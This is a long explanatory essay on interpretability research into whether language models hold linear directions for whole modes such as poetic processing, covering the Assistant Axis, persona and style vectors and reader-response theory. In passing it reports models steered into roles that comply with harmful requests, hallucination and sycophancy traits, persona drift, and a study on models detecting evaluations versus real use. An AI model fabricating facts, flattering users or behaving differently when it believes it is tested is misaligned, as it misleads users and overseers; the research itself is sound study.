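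They tested this by editing one token in the stored sequence and checking whether the network then repeated the edited version. In networks with 64 numbers in their state, edits based on a linear subspace for each position never worked, while edits based on the onion worked 87% of the time. In networks with 1,024 numbers, the linear edits worked every time. The smaller networks plausibly lacked room for the linear subspaces, since 30 possible tokens in nine positions would need 270 directions, while the onion needs only 30.

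The onion representation found by Csordás and colleagues is the clearest counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis, but also the furthest from poetry. Their task was artificial, and they did not test transformers. An onion representation suits a list that the network retrieves in order, whereas a model that used a poetic mode would presumably need access to it at every token.

### Who did what to whom

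A different objection is that adding up concepts loses their arrangement. If an activation were just the sum of vectors for "linguist", "see" and "student", it would be the same whether the linguist saw the student or the student saw the linguist. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that models instead bind each filler, such as a word, to a role, such as subject, and then add up the pairs:

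activation ≈ W(**f**_linguist ⊗ **r**_subject + **f**_see ⊗ **r**_verb + **f**_student ⊗ **r**_object) + **b**

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, so (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 4) contains 3, 4, 6 and 8. W is a matrix that turns the result into an activation, and **b** is a constant vector.

They fitted this formula to sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained over 90% of the variance in three models that produce sentence embeddings, and over 60% in three language models. They also used it to build linear probes about as accurate as trained ones.

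The good fit is weaker evidence for binding than it looks. A simpler account, in which "student as object" and "student as subject" have unrelated vectors, would fit these sentences at least as well because it has fewer constraints. An exploratory test favours binding, because the formula predicted pairs that Zhang and McCoy had left out of the fitting. All of their sentences had the same structure, which they supplied to the formula by hand.

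The account is also more compatible with the linear hypothesis than it first appears. When the role is fixed, "student as object" always adds the same vector, so probing and steering still make sense. Binding would matter for questions such as which word ends which line. A mode that affects a whole text might not need a role, in which case an ordinary direction could be enough.

### Why does linear structure appear?

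One explanation comes from the training objective. In the last layer, the log odds of "queen" over "king" are a linear function of the activation. If mentioning a woman raises those log odds by the same amount in many different texts, training has to move the activation equally far along the difference between the two output vectors each time. Shifts in many different directions would achieve this, but Jiang and colleagues showed in a simplified model of language that gradient descent favours the same direction every time.

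This doesn't explain why some relations are more linear than others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues studied factual relations such as that between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they estimated a linear map from the subject's activation to the activation that produces the answer. They then measured how often using this map to edit the subject's activation changed the model's answer to the intended one.

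Success correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the two names appeared together in the training data. Success was nearly perfect once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it made little difference whether the names appeared together early or late in training.

These are correlations, and nobody in that study retrained a model with altered frequencies to see whether the maps changed. The study also concerns pairs of names, and "poetic" has no obvious pair of terms to count. We therefore can't tell whether "poetic" has a direction from the fact that poems are surely common in training data.

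Statistics of the training data may explain circles as well. Gupta and colleagues cite Prieto and colleagues (2026), in whose work correlations in the data produce cyclical arrangements, and Feucht and colleagues (2026), who show that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute its answer. A shape may therefore reflect which words occur together rather than how the model processes them.

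The biggest gap is that the theory covers the last layer, while Lee and colleagues find that experiments usually report the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues add that most of the nonlinear cases come from the last layer, but they include the number helix in that group, even though Kantamneni and Tegmark had already found it in the output of GPT-J's first layer.

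The gap may exist because the middle layers represent what the text is about, while the last layers prepare the next-token prediction. This is only a guess, and Lee and colleagues list the question as an open problem. A search for a poetic direction should start in the middle layers, where experiments suggest one is most likely to be found, though no theorem guarantees that it exists.

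## Do whole modes of behaviour have directions, as single concepts do?

Gender, sentiment and the day of the week are concepts that a word or passage can express. Poetic processing would be a mode, which is harder to define.

A mode has to last, whereas a concept can matter only briefly. The concept "plural" matters at the word "cars" and may be irrelevant a sentence later, but a model writing a ballad has to stay in the poetic mode until the ballad ends. A mode also changes how the model works, such as how it chooses the next word, and not only what the text is about. An essay about ballads uses the concept of poetry throughout, but a model could write it without any poetic processing.

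An experiment can find a direction without testing whether it lasts. If **u** is the direction and **a**ₜ is the activation at token *t*, most of the studies below measure something like the average projection over a text of T tokens:

(1/T) × (**u** · **a**₁ + **u** · **a**₂ + … + **u** · **a**_T)

Over 100 tokens, the average projection is 2 whether the projection is 2 at every token or 100 at two tokens and zero at the rest. Only the first pattern looks like a mode, so the average alone can't show that a mode is present. Steering experiments have a similar limitation. They don't show whether the model would sustain the effect on its own, because experimenters usually add the vector at every token.

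### The Assistant Axis

The most extensive search for such directions concerns the characters that chat models play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used five system prompts (instructions a chat model receives before the conversation starts) for each of 275 roles, such as editor and ghost. They asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged which answers were in character. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of a role's in-character answers to get a vector for that role.

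They then ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end of the first component, and roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at the other. The roles had similar positions on this component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When the models answered as themselves, their average activation was almost at the evaluator end of this component, but well inside the range of roles on the next nine components.

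Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means:

axis = average activation for default answers − average of the role vectors

The second average includes only vectors from answers in which the model fully played the role. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading component in all three models.

Every role answered the same questions, so the topic of the questions can't explain the axis. Vocabulary might explain part of it, since a ghost and a consultant use different words. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same components in the base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant, and infer that models probably inherit them from their original training text. This result doesn't rule out vocabulary, because the base model was run on the same answers, which the chat model had written.

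The steering experiments are better evidence that the axis affects behaviour. The researchers told the models to play 50 assistant-like roles, such as debugger and lawyer, and asked them questions such as "Who are you?". Without steering, the models usually played the role but still identified themselves as AI. When steered away from the Assistant end, Qwen tended to invent birthplaces and years of professional experience, Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman identities about equally often.

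In another test, the prompts assigned the model a role likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards the Assistant end significantly reduced the rate, often because the model engaged with the question but redirected it to something harmless. Steering along the axis therefore affects which requests a model will carry out, as well as how it describes itself.

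It is less clear whether a model's position on the axis lasts by itself. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the Assistant end when the user wanted help with code, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or asked about the model's own nature. The latest user message predicted the model's position fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change since the model's previous answer poorly (0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. Similarly, a poetic mode might last only because the model works out again at each new line, from the verse before it, what kind of text it is in.

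### Poetic prose from a direction that is not about poetry

When Lu and colleagues steered the models further from the Assistant end, the models often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. One prompt told Gemma to be a statistician and asked whether it was a large language model. Its steered answer included "Sample size, the very breath of significance, whispers its secrets to me." Llama, playing a strategic planner, called itself Ethan Thompson without steering. With steering, it called itself Ka'zion and wrote about weaving the tapestry of tomorrow.

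Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers are based, says in its summary of the work that the model sometimes produced "esoteric, poetic prose, regardless of the prompt". The evidence for "regardless of the prompt" is narrow, because the published examples all combine an assigned role with a question about the model's identity. The prompts didn't ask for this style, since they assigned roles such as accountant and nutritionist. The output was prose, without metre or rhyme. The judge's category for it covered theatrical, metaphorical and esoteric answers, so the study didn't separately measure how poetic they were.

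The axis could overlap with a poetic direction, even though nobody computed it by contrasting poems with prose. "Bard" was among the five most extreme roles on the leading component in Gemma and Llama. "Poet" was among the five roles least similar to the default Assistant in Gemma and Qwen, and "poetic" was among the five least similar traits in Gemma. If the direction away from the Assistant had a cosine of 0.4 with a poetic direction, moving an activation 10 units along the first would also move it 4 units along the second.

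Anthropic suggests that the style may instead be a shared behaviour at the extreme of "average role-playing". The axis contrasts the default with an average over all the roles, so traits peculiar to one role, such as the pirate or the accountant, mostly cancel out, which may leave a general theatrical manner. If so, a model could produce poetic prose without having a direction specifically for poetry.

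Poetic output after steering doesn't show that the vector represents poetic processing. If a researcher compares poems that a model wrote on request with its ordinary answers, the difference of means may mostly be the Assistant Axis, because only the ordinary answers are in the Assistant's voice. Comparing the model's responses as a bard with its responses as a pirate would avoid this, since both roles are far from the Assistant.

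Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, started from literary style and found the same connection. They used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations of Gemma 3 4B while it answered as itself, played one of four characters or wrote a story. After filtering, 529 learned directions remained across three layers. Steering along 92 of them made the text more vivid, with more literary and poetic devices, whatever its theme. Steering against 11 of those 92 also brought back the Assistant's voice or manner.

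They also steered with random directions as a control. Of the 86 random directions that had a consistent effect on the text, only one made it more literary. So in this model at least, poetic devices are not simply a general effect of strong steering.

Two of the directions show why persistence matters. Feature 4360 was active on only 1–3% of tokens, mainly on a line break just before the reply, like a switch. Feature 133 stayed active over continuous stretches of a character's speech, covering 21–43% of tokens. It was active at some point in every story but in only 4.3% of the model's default answers. Steering along it added poetic devices and more developed characters, and steering against it brought back the Assistant's ordinary style.

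Danilov and colleagues see both features as parts of an "Immersive Simulation Mode", which they describe as distributed and possibly a matter of degree. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely removed the associated behaviour, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Feature 133 is therefore some of the best evidence that a direction can stay active for as long as a mode should, but weaker evidence that one direction is the whole mode. None of the three settings asked for poems, so the poetic devices may belong to fiction in general. A model can also write a story without poetic devices, or a poem in its own voice.

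### Traits such as sycophancy

The role vectors build on persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector represents a trait rather than a character. To compute one, a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study answers the same questions under both, and a judge scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. The persona vector is the average activation on the answers that show the trait minus the average on those that suppress it. Lu and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues used such vectors to monitor and steer traits, and to detect when further training had changed a model's character. (Refusing requests is another behaviour that researchers have influenced by ablating a single direction.)

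Some of these traits fit the definition of a mode well. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines the hallucination trait as fabricating facts to seem knowledgeable when uncertain, which a model could do on any topic. Its "humorous" persona, which uses jokes, puns and playful language, is closer to poetry. Many of these features would appear in the text itself, so a vector for humour might partly detect puns.

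The two groups of answers also follow different instructions. Attention can carry information from the system prompt to every token of the answer, so a persona vector may partly represent "the prompt asked for humour" instead of "this text is humorous".

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the two methods and reports that a persona vector for the Assistant had a cosine of 0.83 with the published Assistant Axis. This agreement is partly built in, because the contrasting roles came from the far end of that axis. The Assistant's direction also differs somewhat between languages. Persona vectors built in other languages had an average cosine with the English one of 0.92 for languages with plenty of training data, but 0.71 for those with little.

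*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering along such a vector may work on some prompts and not others, or push the output too far.

### Reasoning or recall?

Reasoning would be a mode in a stronger sense than playing a character, because it concerns how the model reaches an answer. Hong and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single direction separates questions that require reasoning from those that require memory. Nabi (2026) tested this in *Beyond Fixed Directions* on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length.

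The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The difference of means reached 1.00 at its best layer, and a probe using all 1,024 numbers could do no better. But a classifier that used only the words in the questions, with no access to the model, reached 0.991. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words, so a direction could separate them even if the model didn't represent reasoning.

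Nabi also took each activation from the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. The direction may therefore represent the kind of question the model has just read. To show that it represents reasoning, one would have to track the activations along it while the model works on the problem.

In the second part of the test, Nabi checked whether training changes the direction by recomputing it in a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 over the 28 layers, with a low of 0.17 around layer 15. Each model's own direction still separated the questions perfectly.

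A cosine of 0.45 is about 14 standard deviations above chance in 1,024 dimensions, so the directions are still related. The perfect scores come from directions fitted to each model, so they don't show whether the old direction would still work in the new model. Nabi also compared each layer only with the same layer after training, so the cosines don't measure how far the direction changes from one layer to the next. For poetry, it is safest to recompute the direction for every model and layer.

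### Emotional tone and other styles

Style is closer to poetic processing than either character or reasoning. In 2024, Konen and colleagues proposed a simple way to compute a style vector. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, give the formula. For a target style *t* and *s* other styles *c*₁ to *c*ₛ, the vector at a given layer is

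**v**(*t*) = ā(*t*) − (1/*s*) × (ā(*c*₁) + … + ā(*c*ₛ)),

where ā is the average activation over texts in a style. Steering then adds λ**v**(*t*) to the activation at each layer, with λ setting the strength. The method needs only a labelled collection of texts, so a researcher could apply it to poems, news reports and recipes without having to name the opposite of a poem.

Diallo and colleagues built vectors for six emotions from Reddit comments and used them to steer a version of Llama 3 8B. They then asked 190 people to rate the model's text from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for how easy it was to understand.

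| Target emotion | Average rating without steering | Average rating at the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers noticed every emotion except surprise. A lack of examples can't explain that failure, because the surprise vector was built from 5,839 comments, compared with 814 for fear and 881 for disgust. Strong steering also made the texts harder to understand, and joy peaked at 4.63 before falling again. Diallo and colleagues recommend a moderate strength of about 0.15, less than half the maximum they tested.

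The vectors weren't always specific to their emotion. Steering towards anger raised an automatic classifier's anger score from about 0.05 to 0.2, but it raised the disgust score more, from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Topic may also have affected the vectors, since disgusted comments probably mention more disgusting things than joyful ones do, and a difference of means would include that. Poems and recipes differ in topic even more than these comments do.

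Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, avoided the topic problem by looking for style within answers to a single prompt. They generated 30 answers, averaged each answer's activations in the second-to-last layer, and took the two leading principal components. To name a component, they steered the model in both directions along it and asked another model for one word describing the difference in style. Separately, eight people listed the style controls they would want for each of 20 prompts.

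In Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the names matched something that people had asked for. When the researchers analysed embeddings of the answers' text, from a separate model, instead of the activations, the figure was 38.4%, and the components mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. The gap suggests that style is easier to find in activations than in text. But part of the gap may arise because steering can exaggerate a slight difference until it is easy to name, and text embeddings have no equivalent step.

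In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the match was only 35.3%, because layout and sentence structure dominated the leading components. The researchers didn't control for length or formatting in any of the models, so some of the successful components may partly reflect length or formatting too. The strongest difference between free answers to "write about the sea" might be whether the text has short lines.

The method also finds new components for every prompt. In Qwen3.5-4B, the same style names usually reappeared when the researchers sampled new answers to a prompt, but two components with the same name, such as "formal" in a letter and "formal" in a recipe, could still have different directions.

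### Reasoning modes in matching prose

*Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content* reports a small 2026 experiment designed to vary the mode while holding format constant. Llama 3.2 3B wrote about everyday topics, such as how to ride a bike, under instructions to reason in one of five modes: linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive or dialectical. Every instruction also required flowing paragraphs. A classifier was then trained to identify the mode from measurements of the model's internal state, and tested only on topics that were not in its training data.

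It was right about 70% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An earlier run, which used different modes and didn't control the format, reached 93% accuracy, but a language model that read only the text scored 91%. Holding the format constant removed much of the easy signal.

A classifier that used only word counts from the text still got 68%, almost the same as the one that used internal measurements. For the contrastive mode, word counts got 95% and internal measurements got 60%, because phrases such as "in contrast" are easy to count. Only the Socratic mode was clearly easier to identify from internal measurements, at 65% compared with 45% for word counts and 28% for the language model. That comparison used only 18 Socratic texts.

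In a further analysis, a small neural network reached 78% accuracy using the internal measurements and 14% using word counts. The 14% is worse than guessing, and a simpler method had reached 68% with the same kind of word counts. The neural network had overfitted, so its low score is weak evidence of how much information the words contain.

The most useful control was a prompt swap, which addresses the worry about persona vectors. The system prompt contained an instruction to use Socratic reasoning, but the user then asked for a linear explanation, and the model wrote one. The internal measurements could not distinguish these texts from ordinary linear ones, which suggests that the measurements reflected what the model was doing and not just an instruction in its context. A poetic version of the test would put a request for a poem in the system prompt and then have the user ask for plain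 prose.

This experiment doesn't support a linear direction for reasoning modes. Linear methods failed to separate the modes, and most of the signal came from statistics about attention and the information it stores for later tokens. Adding measurements of the residual stream made the results worse. But those measurements were leading principal components, and topic accounted for more of the variation between texts than reasoning mode did. Keeping only those components could have removed a small but consistent direction for the mode before classification.

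## What would count as poetic processing in a language model?

"Poetic" can describe what a text is about, how it looks on the page, how it uses language or how someone reads it. Poems tend to differ from prose in several of these ways at once, so a direction that separates poems from prose could track any of them. The claim that a model has a "poetry direction" could therefore mean that any of four properties raises the projection:

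- **Topic:** the text is about poems, poets or poetry.
- **Layout:** the text has the line breaks and stanzas of verse.
- **Devices:** the text uses rhyme, metre, figurative language or unusual diction.
- **Treatment:** the model is treating the text as a poem, and so processes the words differently from how it would process the same words as prose.

Of the four, only treatment would be a mode. The other three can occur without it, or without one another. For example, Gemma's steered sentence about sample size used a poetic device, but it was laid out as prose and its subject was statistics.

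### Features labelled "poetry"

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, lists a feature in GPT-2 small that a language model labeled "references to poetry". The feature is active on 0.083% of tokens in a sample of web text. The words whose scores it raises most are "laureate", "poems", "poem", "poetry" and "poet".

These words are useful for writing about poetry. A news story about a new poet laureate would contain several of them, while a poem about the sea might contain none. We can't conclude from the label that GPT-2 uses this feature to process verse.

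A feature in Gemma 2 9B is harder to interpret. Its label on Neuronpedia is "references to poetry and poetic elements in literature", but the token it promotes most is "Poe", followed by "poetic". "Poe" could be Edgar Allan Poe's surname or the start of "poem". The feature also promotes the Spanish "poética" and the Cyrillic fragment "поэ", which begins the Russian words for "poet" and "poem", so it isn't only about English spelling. It seems to combine the topic of poetry with a family of similar-looking words.

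The words a feature promotes don't fully determine what activates it, so the GPT-2 feature might also be active throughout sonnets that never mention poetry. Testing this would require running the model on such sonnets and on essays about poetry. Without that test, the treatment claim remains open, although these pages support the topic claim.

### Is poetry in the text or in the reading?

In *Linguistics and Poetics*, first published in 1960, Jakobson (1987) listed six functions of language, such as conveying facts, expressing emotion and keeping a conversation going. One of the six, the poetic function, is a focus on "the message for its own sake", meaning the wording rather than what it refers to.

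Jakobson explained how this works with a sentence about a sleeping child. The speaker chooses among "child", "kid", "youngster" and "tot", then among "sleeps", "dozes", "nods" and "naps". Ordinarily, the words on each list are alternatives because they are similar in meaning, while neighbouring words only have to combine. In poetry, the words in the sequence also have to match one another, for example in their stresses or sounds. This can happen outside poetry too. In one of Jakobson's examples, a girl always said "the horrible Harry", although "dreadful" or "disgusting" would have expressed her dislike equally well. In the campaign slogan "I like Ike", all three words share a vowel sound, and "like" contains the whole sound of "Ike".

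For Jakobson, the poetic function is present to some degree in many texts and dominates only in poetry. Advertising jingles and "Thirty days hath September" are verse, but they use the poetic function to serve another purpose. If a model worked this way, poetic processing would be a matter of degree, and some rhyming texts would involve little of it. *A critique of Jakobson’s deduction of the “poetic function”* (2026) argues that his attempt to deduce this function from the other five contains fallacies. Such fallacies would undermine the claim that the function must exist, but an experiment requires only a testable definition.

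The literary critic Stanley Fish gave the reader the main role in making a text a poem. His *How to Recognize a Poem When You See One* describes a morning in 1971 when one class's reading assignment was still on the blackboard as the next class came in. It was a column of surnames: Jacobs-Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman. He drew a frame around it, wrote "p. 43" at the top and told the students, who had been studying seventeenth-century religious verse, that it was a religious poem.

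The students interpreted it without difficulty. They read "Jacobs" as a reference to Jacob's ladder, "Rosenbaum" (German for "rose tree") as the Virgin Mary and "Thorne" as the crown of thorns. One student counted letters and reported that the most prominent were S, O and N. Fish concluded that the students found poetic features because they already believed that it was a poem, rather than recognising it as a poem by its features.

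Fish reports getting the same result at nine or ten universities, and claims that any list of names would work. But he had no comparison group that saw the list without being told it was a poem. The names were also arranged in a roughly centred column, and the first student to speak thought the shape might be a cross or an altar, so the layout helped students read the list as a poem. Students found "Hayes" the hardest name to interpret, which suggests that the words limit the effect of calling a text a poem.

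### What genre labels do to human readers

Zwaan (1991), in *Some parameters of literary and news comprehension*, ran a controlled experiment with prose. Ten students first tried to judge whether excerpts came from Dutch novels or newspapers, and got only 57% right. Zwaan then gave six of the more ambiguous excerpts to 40 other students, telling half that all the texts came from novels and half that they all came from newspapers.

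The "novel" group read more slowly, taking 332 milliseconds per word compared with 289 for the "newspaper" group, after adjustment for each reader's usual speed. The "novel" group also remembered the wording better. When Zwaan replaced some words with synonyms, this group could tell the original from the replacement 66% of the time, compared with 55% for the "newspaper" group and 50% for guessing. The "novel" group also filled in 31% of the words missing from another excerpt, compared with 22% for the "newspaper" group.

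*Effect of Genre Expectations on Text Comprehension* (Zwaan, 1994) reports two later experiments that found the same advantages, but also found that readers who expected literature remembered the situation in the text less well than those who expected news. This makes it less likely that the literary label simply made people try harder, since more effort should have helped with both kinds of memory.

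Unlike Zwaan, Hanauer used poems in *The genre-specific hypothesis of reading* (1998), comparing four Hebrew poems with four encyclopedia entries. Nineteen readers spent 2.38 seconds per word on the poems and 1.42 on the entries. Immediately afterwards, they could supply 3.22 of five missing words from a poem, compared with 2.42 from an entry. But a control group who had never seen the texts guessed 1.24 words for the poems and 0.76 for the entries, so more than half of the apparent memory advantage could be because the poems' missing words were easier to guess. Hanauer also acknowledges that, because the poems and entries were different texts, the study can't separate the effects of textual features from those of readers' habits.

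Blohm, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Poetry and Prose*, solved that problem by using identical texts. They asked 32 German speakers to read short passages aloud, either as prose or as four-line stanzas that the instructions called poetry. Readers spent 60 milliseconds per character on the stanzas and 57 on the prose. They also read the stanzas with a more pronounced rhythm, even at the beginning of a text, before its metre could emerge. But the label and the layout changed together, so either could have caused these effects. Blohm and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fechino and colleagues in which a poetry layout slowed readers down.

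Layout and labels can have separate effects. Hanauer (2019), in *Intermediate states of literariness*, gave 215 people soldiers' stories laid out as poetry or prose and labeled as fact or fiction. The poetic form increased empathy and sympathy. The "fact" label increased empathy and perspective-taking, and the two effects appeared to be additive. The study did not make the comparison that matters most here, in which the same layout is labeled a poem in one condition and prose in another.

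In *The literary genre effect* (2019), the text's own properties mattered more than readers' expectations. Participants expected a story of high or low literary merit, then read one of two versions that differed by a single word, which made the story either science fiction or realism. Garza (2021) notes that major studies of literary reading have favoured the view that the text, rather than the reader, mainly directs the process. So the evidence from people supports a weaker claim than Fish's: labels can change how people read a text but do not create everything they find in it.

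### An equivalent for language models

These experiments provide hypotheses about language models but no evidence about them. For example, slower reading has no direct equivalent in a transformer, which passes every token through the same layers whether or not the text is a poem.

Zwaan's trade-off in memory is easier to adapt. One could give the model the same passage twice, labeled as a poem in one run and as a news report in the other. If the label changes how the model processes the passage, its activations might retain more information about exact words and sounds in the poem run, and perhaps less about the events. Jakobson's account suggests that the poem label would also make the model more likely to predict words that echo the sounds of earlier ones. A model might show either effect, or process poems in a way that has no human counterpart.

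Suppose that **u** is a candidate direction, and that **a**ₜ is the activation at token *t* of the passage. The effect of the label at that token is

Δₜ = **u** · (**a**ₜ after "poem" − **a**ₜ after "news report").

Under treatment, Δₜ should stay positive through much of the passage, but that isn't enough to show treatment. As with persona vectors, **u** might only record the prompt's wording, in this case the word "poem". The model must also process the passage differently, such as by changing its predictions in the way Jakobson's account suggests.

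### Six hard cases

Unusual texts can distinguish the four claims better than ordinary poems and essays can. For each claim, the table gives the predicted projection if the direction tracks only that claim's property. Of the texts in the table, only the essay is about poetry.

| Text | Topic | Layout | Devices | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sonnet printed as a paragraph | Low | Low | High | High if the model recognises it as a poem |
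| A news report broken into lines | Low | High | Low | Low, unless the line breaks make the model treat it as a poem |
| A prose poem | Low | Low | High for imagery, low for rhyme and metre | High if the model recognises it as a poem |
| An essay about poetry | High | Low | Low, except in quotations | Low, except in quotations |
| Greeting-card verse | Low | High | High | Uncertain; on Jakobson's account, lower than for a lyric poem |
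| A shopping list introduced as a poem | Low on the list itself | High if each item has its own line | Low | Higher than for the same list introduced as a shopping list |

The essay is the cleanest test of topic, and the broken-up news report is a good one of layout. The sonnet in a paragraph rules out a pure layout direction, but it can't separate detecting poetic devices from treating the text as a poem, because a model may do the second as a result of detecting the rhymes. Greeting-card verse raises the same problem in reverse, since it has every outward sign of a poem but its main purpose is to convey a greeting.

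The shopping list is the most informative case for treatment, because its words and line breaks can stay the same while the introduction changes. However, the introduction contains the word "poem", which could also increase activation along a topic direction. A useful control would introduce the same words as a shopping list from a poet's kitchen, which brings up poetry without calling the list a poem. A capable model might also process the text as an ordinary shopping list even when the introduction calls it a poem, so a negative result on this case alone would be hard to interpret.

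A direction may track a mixture of properties. Suppose that verse layout adds 2 to the projection, devices add 2 and treatment adds 1. An ordinary sonnet scores 5 and an ordinary essay 0, which looks like perfect separation. The sonnet in a paragraph scores 3, if the model still treats it as a poem, and the news report in lines scores 2. The shopping list scores 3 when the model accepts that it is a poem and 2 otherwise. In this example, treatment contributes only a fifth of the original difference between the sonnet and the essay. (Building enough matched texts to estimate such contributions is a separate problem.)

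### Reading a poem and writing one

A model that summarises a sonnet in plain English reads a poem but doesn't write one, whereas a model asked to "write a sonnet about rain" has no verse to read until it has written some. A direction that marks reading a poem might therefore be absent when a model starts writing one.

Recognising verse in a prompt and continuing its own verse could use some of the same computations in a transformer, because it computes a prediction after every token, whether the token came from the user or from the model itself. But to answer a question about a poem, a model must also represent that its answer should be in prose. It could therefore have separate directions for "this text is a poem" and "write a poem now", and researchers should specify which one an experiment is meant to find.

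A further complication is that models often reuse certain forms and words when they write poems. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) examined 5,760 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, written in response to requests for 24 forms and styles. Four-line stanzas made up 67% of GPT-3.5's stanzas and 60% of GPT-4's, compared with 17% in a sample of published poems. Both models tended to use rhyme, a regular iambic rhythm and words such as "heart" and "whisper". When asked for a limerick, which normally has five lines, GPT-4 once wrote five four-line stanzas.

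Much of a direction computed from poems like these might represent rhyming quatrains about hearts. The direction might work well on the model's own poems but fail on free verse by other writers. When the model writes, poetic treatment should affect how it chooses words, for instance whether it prepares for a rhyme before reaching it. The treatment should also occur in forms that don't rhyme.

### If form is what makes a poem

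Perhaps it is a mistake to separate treatment from layout and devices, because form is part of what poetry is. Jakobson thought verse was built on the matching of syllables, stresses and pauses. *so much depends / upon / a whitespace* (Bhyravajjula, Walsh and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19,000 published poems, describes the distribution of whitespace as an integral part of a poem's meaning. On this view, removing a poem's lines, sounds and figures of speech leaves nothing poetic to look for.

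The objection is strongest against experiments that strip poems of their form. It is weaker against experiments that keep the form and change only the label, as with the shopping list, because these test whether anything varies while the form stays the same. Prose poems also show that a poem doesn't need verse layout, and the published sample used by Walsh and colleagues includes 475 of them. A language model may have learned from poems without their original layout, because Bhyravajjula and colleagues found that different ways of processing text can significantly change the whitespace.

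The objection could still be right about a particular model, and an experiment could test this. If the projection depended only on layout and poetic devices, and calling a text a poem changed nothing else about how the model processed it, the model would have detectors for the parts of poetry but no separate poetic mode. That result would fit the view that nothing poetic remains once the form is gone.

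Researchers would, however, have to test labels on texts with different amounts of poetic form before concluding that treating a text as poetry adds nothing. *Literarinesses* (2025) argues that a text's features, the way people read it and the experience they have are mutually dependent. If something similar is true of models, a label might have no effect on a shopping list but a large effect on an ambiguous prose poem, whose words can support a poetic reading.

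## How is a candidate direction computed, and when is a good score evidence?

All of these tests need a candidate direction **u**, which takes a few lines of code to compute. Judging it is harder, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups of texts.

### From texts to scores

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used a typical procedure to find a direction in Llama 3.3 70B that distinguishes tests from real use. For poetry the steps would be:

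1. Collect a contrast set, such as poems and prose passages on the same subjects, and set some of the texts aside.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activation of each token at one layer.
3. Reduce each text to a single vector, either by averaging its activations or by keeping only the last one.
4. Compute a direction from the vectors of the remaining texts.
5. Project the held-out texts onto the direction and measure how well the projections separate poems from prose.

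The choice of token in step 3 matters more than it seems to. The activation at the last token can include information from all the earlier tokens through attention, which is why Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used it in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. But it also represents the last token itself. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth direction using statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Activations at the final word sometimes clustered by that word, such as "China", whether or not the statements were true, so they used the full stop instead. Poems often end on a rhyme word, so it would be sensible to end every text in the contrast set with the same token.

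Averaging over tokens reduces this problem, but it includes early activations that may contain little sign of poetry, because a transformer computes them without access to the later words. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, computed sentiment directions from two separate halves of their data and checked whether the two agreed. For English and Hausa, directions from the last token agreed better than directions from averages in all four models they tested. For Yoruba, the results were mixed. Neither choice is a safe default, and reporting both takes little extra work.

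### Six texts in two dimensions

The simplest direction is the difference of means. If μ₊ is the average vector of the poems and μ₋ that of the prose passages, then

**v** = μ₊ − μ₋ and **u** = **v** / ‖**v**‖,

where ‖**v**‖ is the length of **v**.

Suppose each activation in a model has two numbers. Three poems have the vectors (15, 7), (3, 7) and (9, 4), and three prose passages have (12, 1), (0, 1) and (6, 4). The poems average (9, 6) and the prose passages (6, 2), so the difference is **v** = (3, 4). Dividing **v** by its length, 5, gives **u** = (0.6, 0.8).

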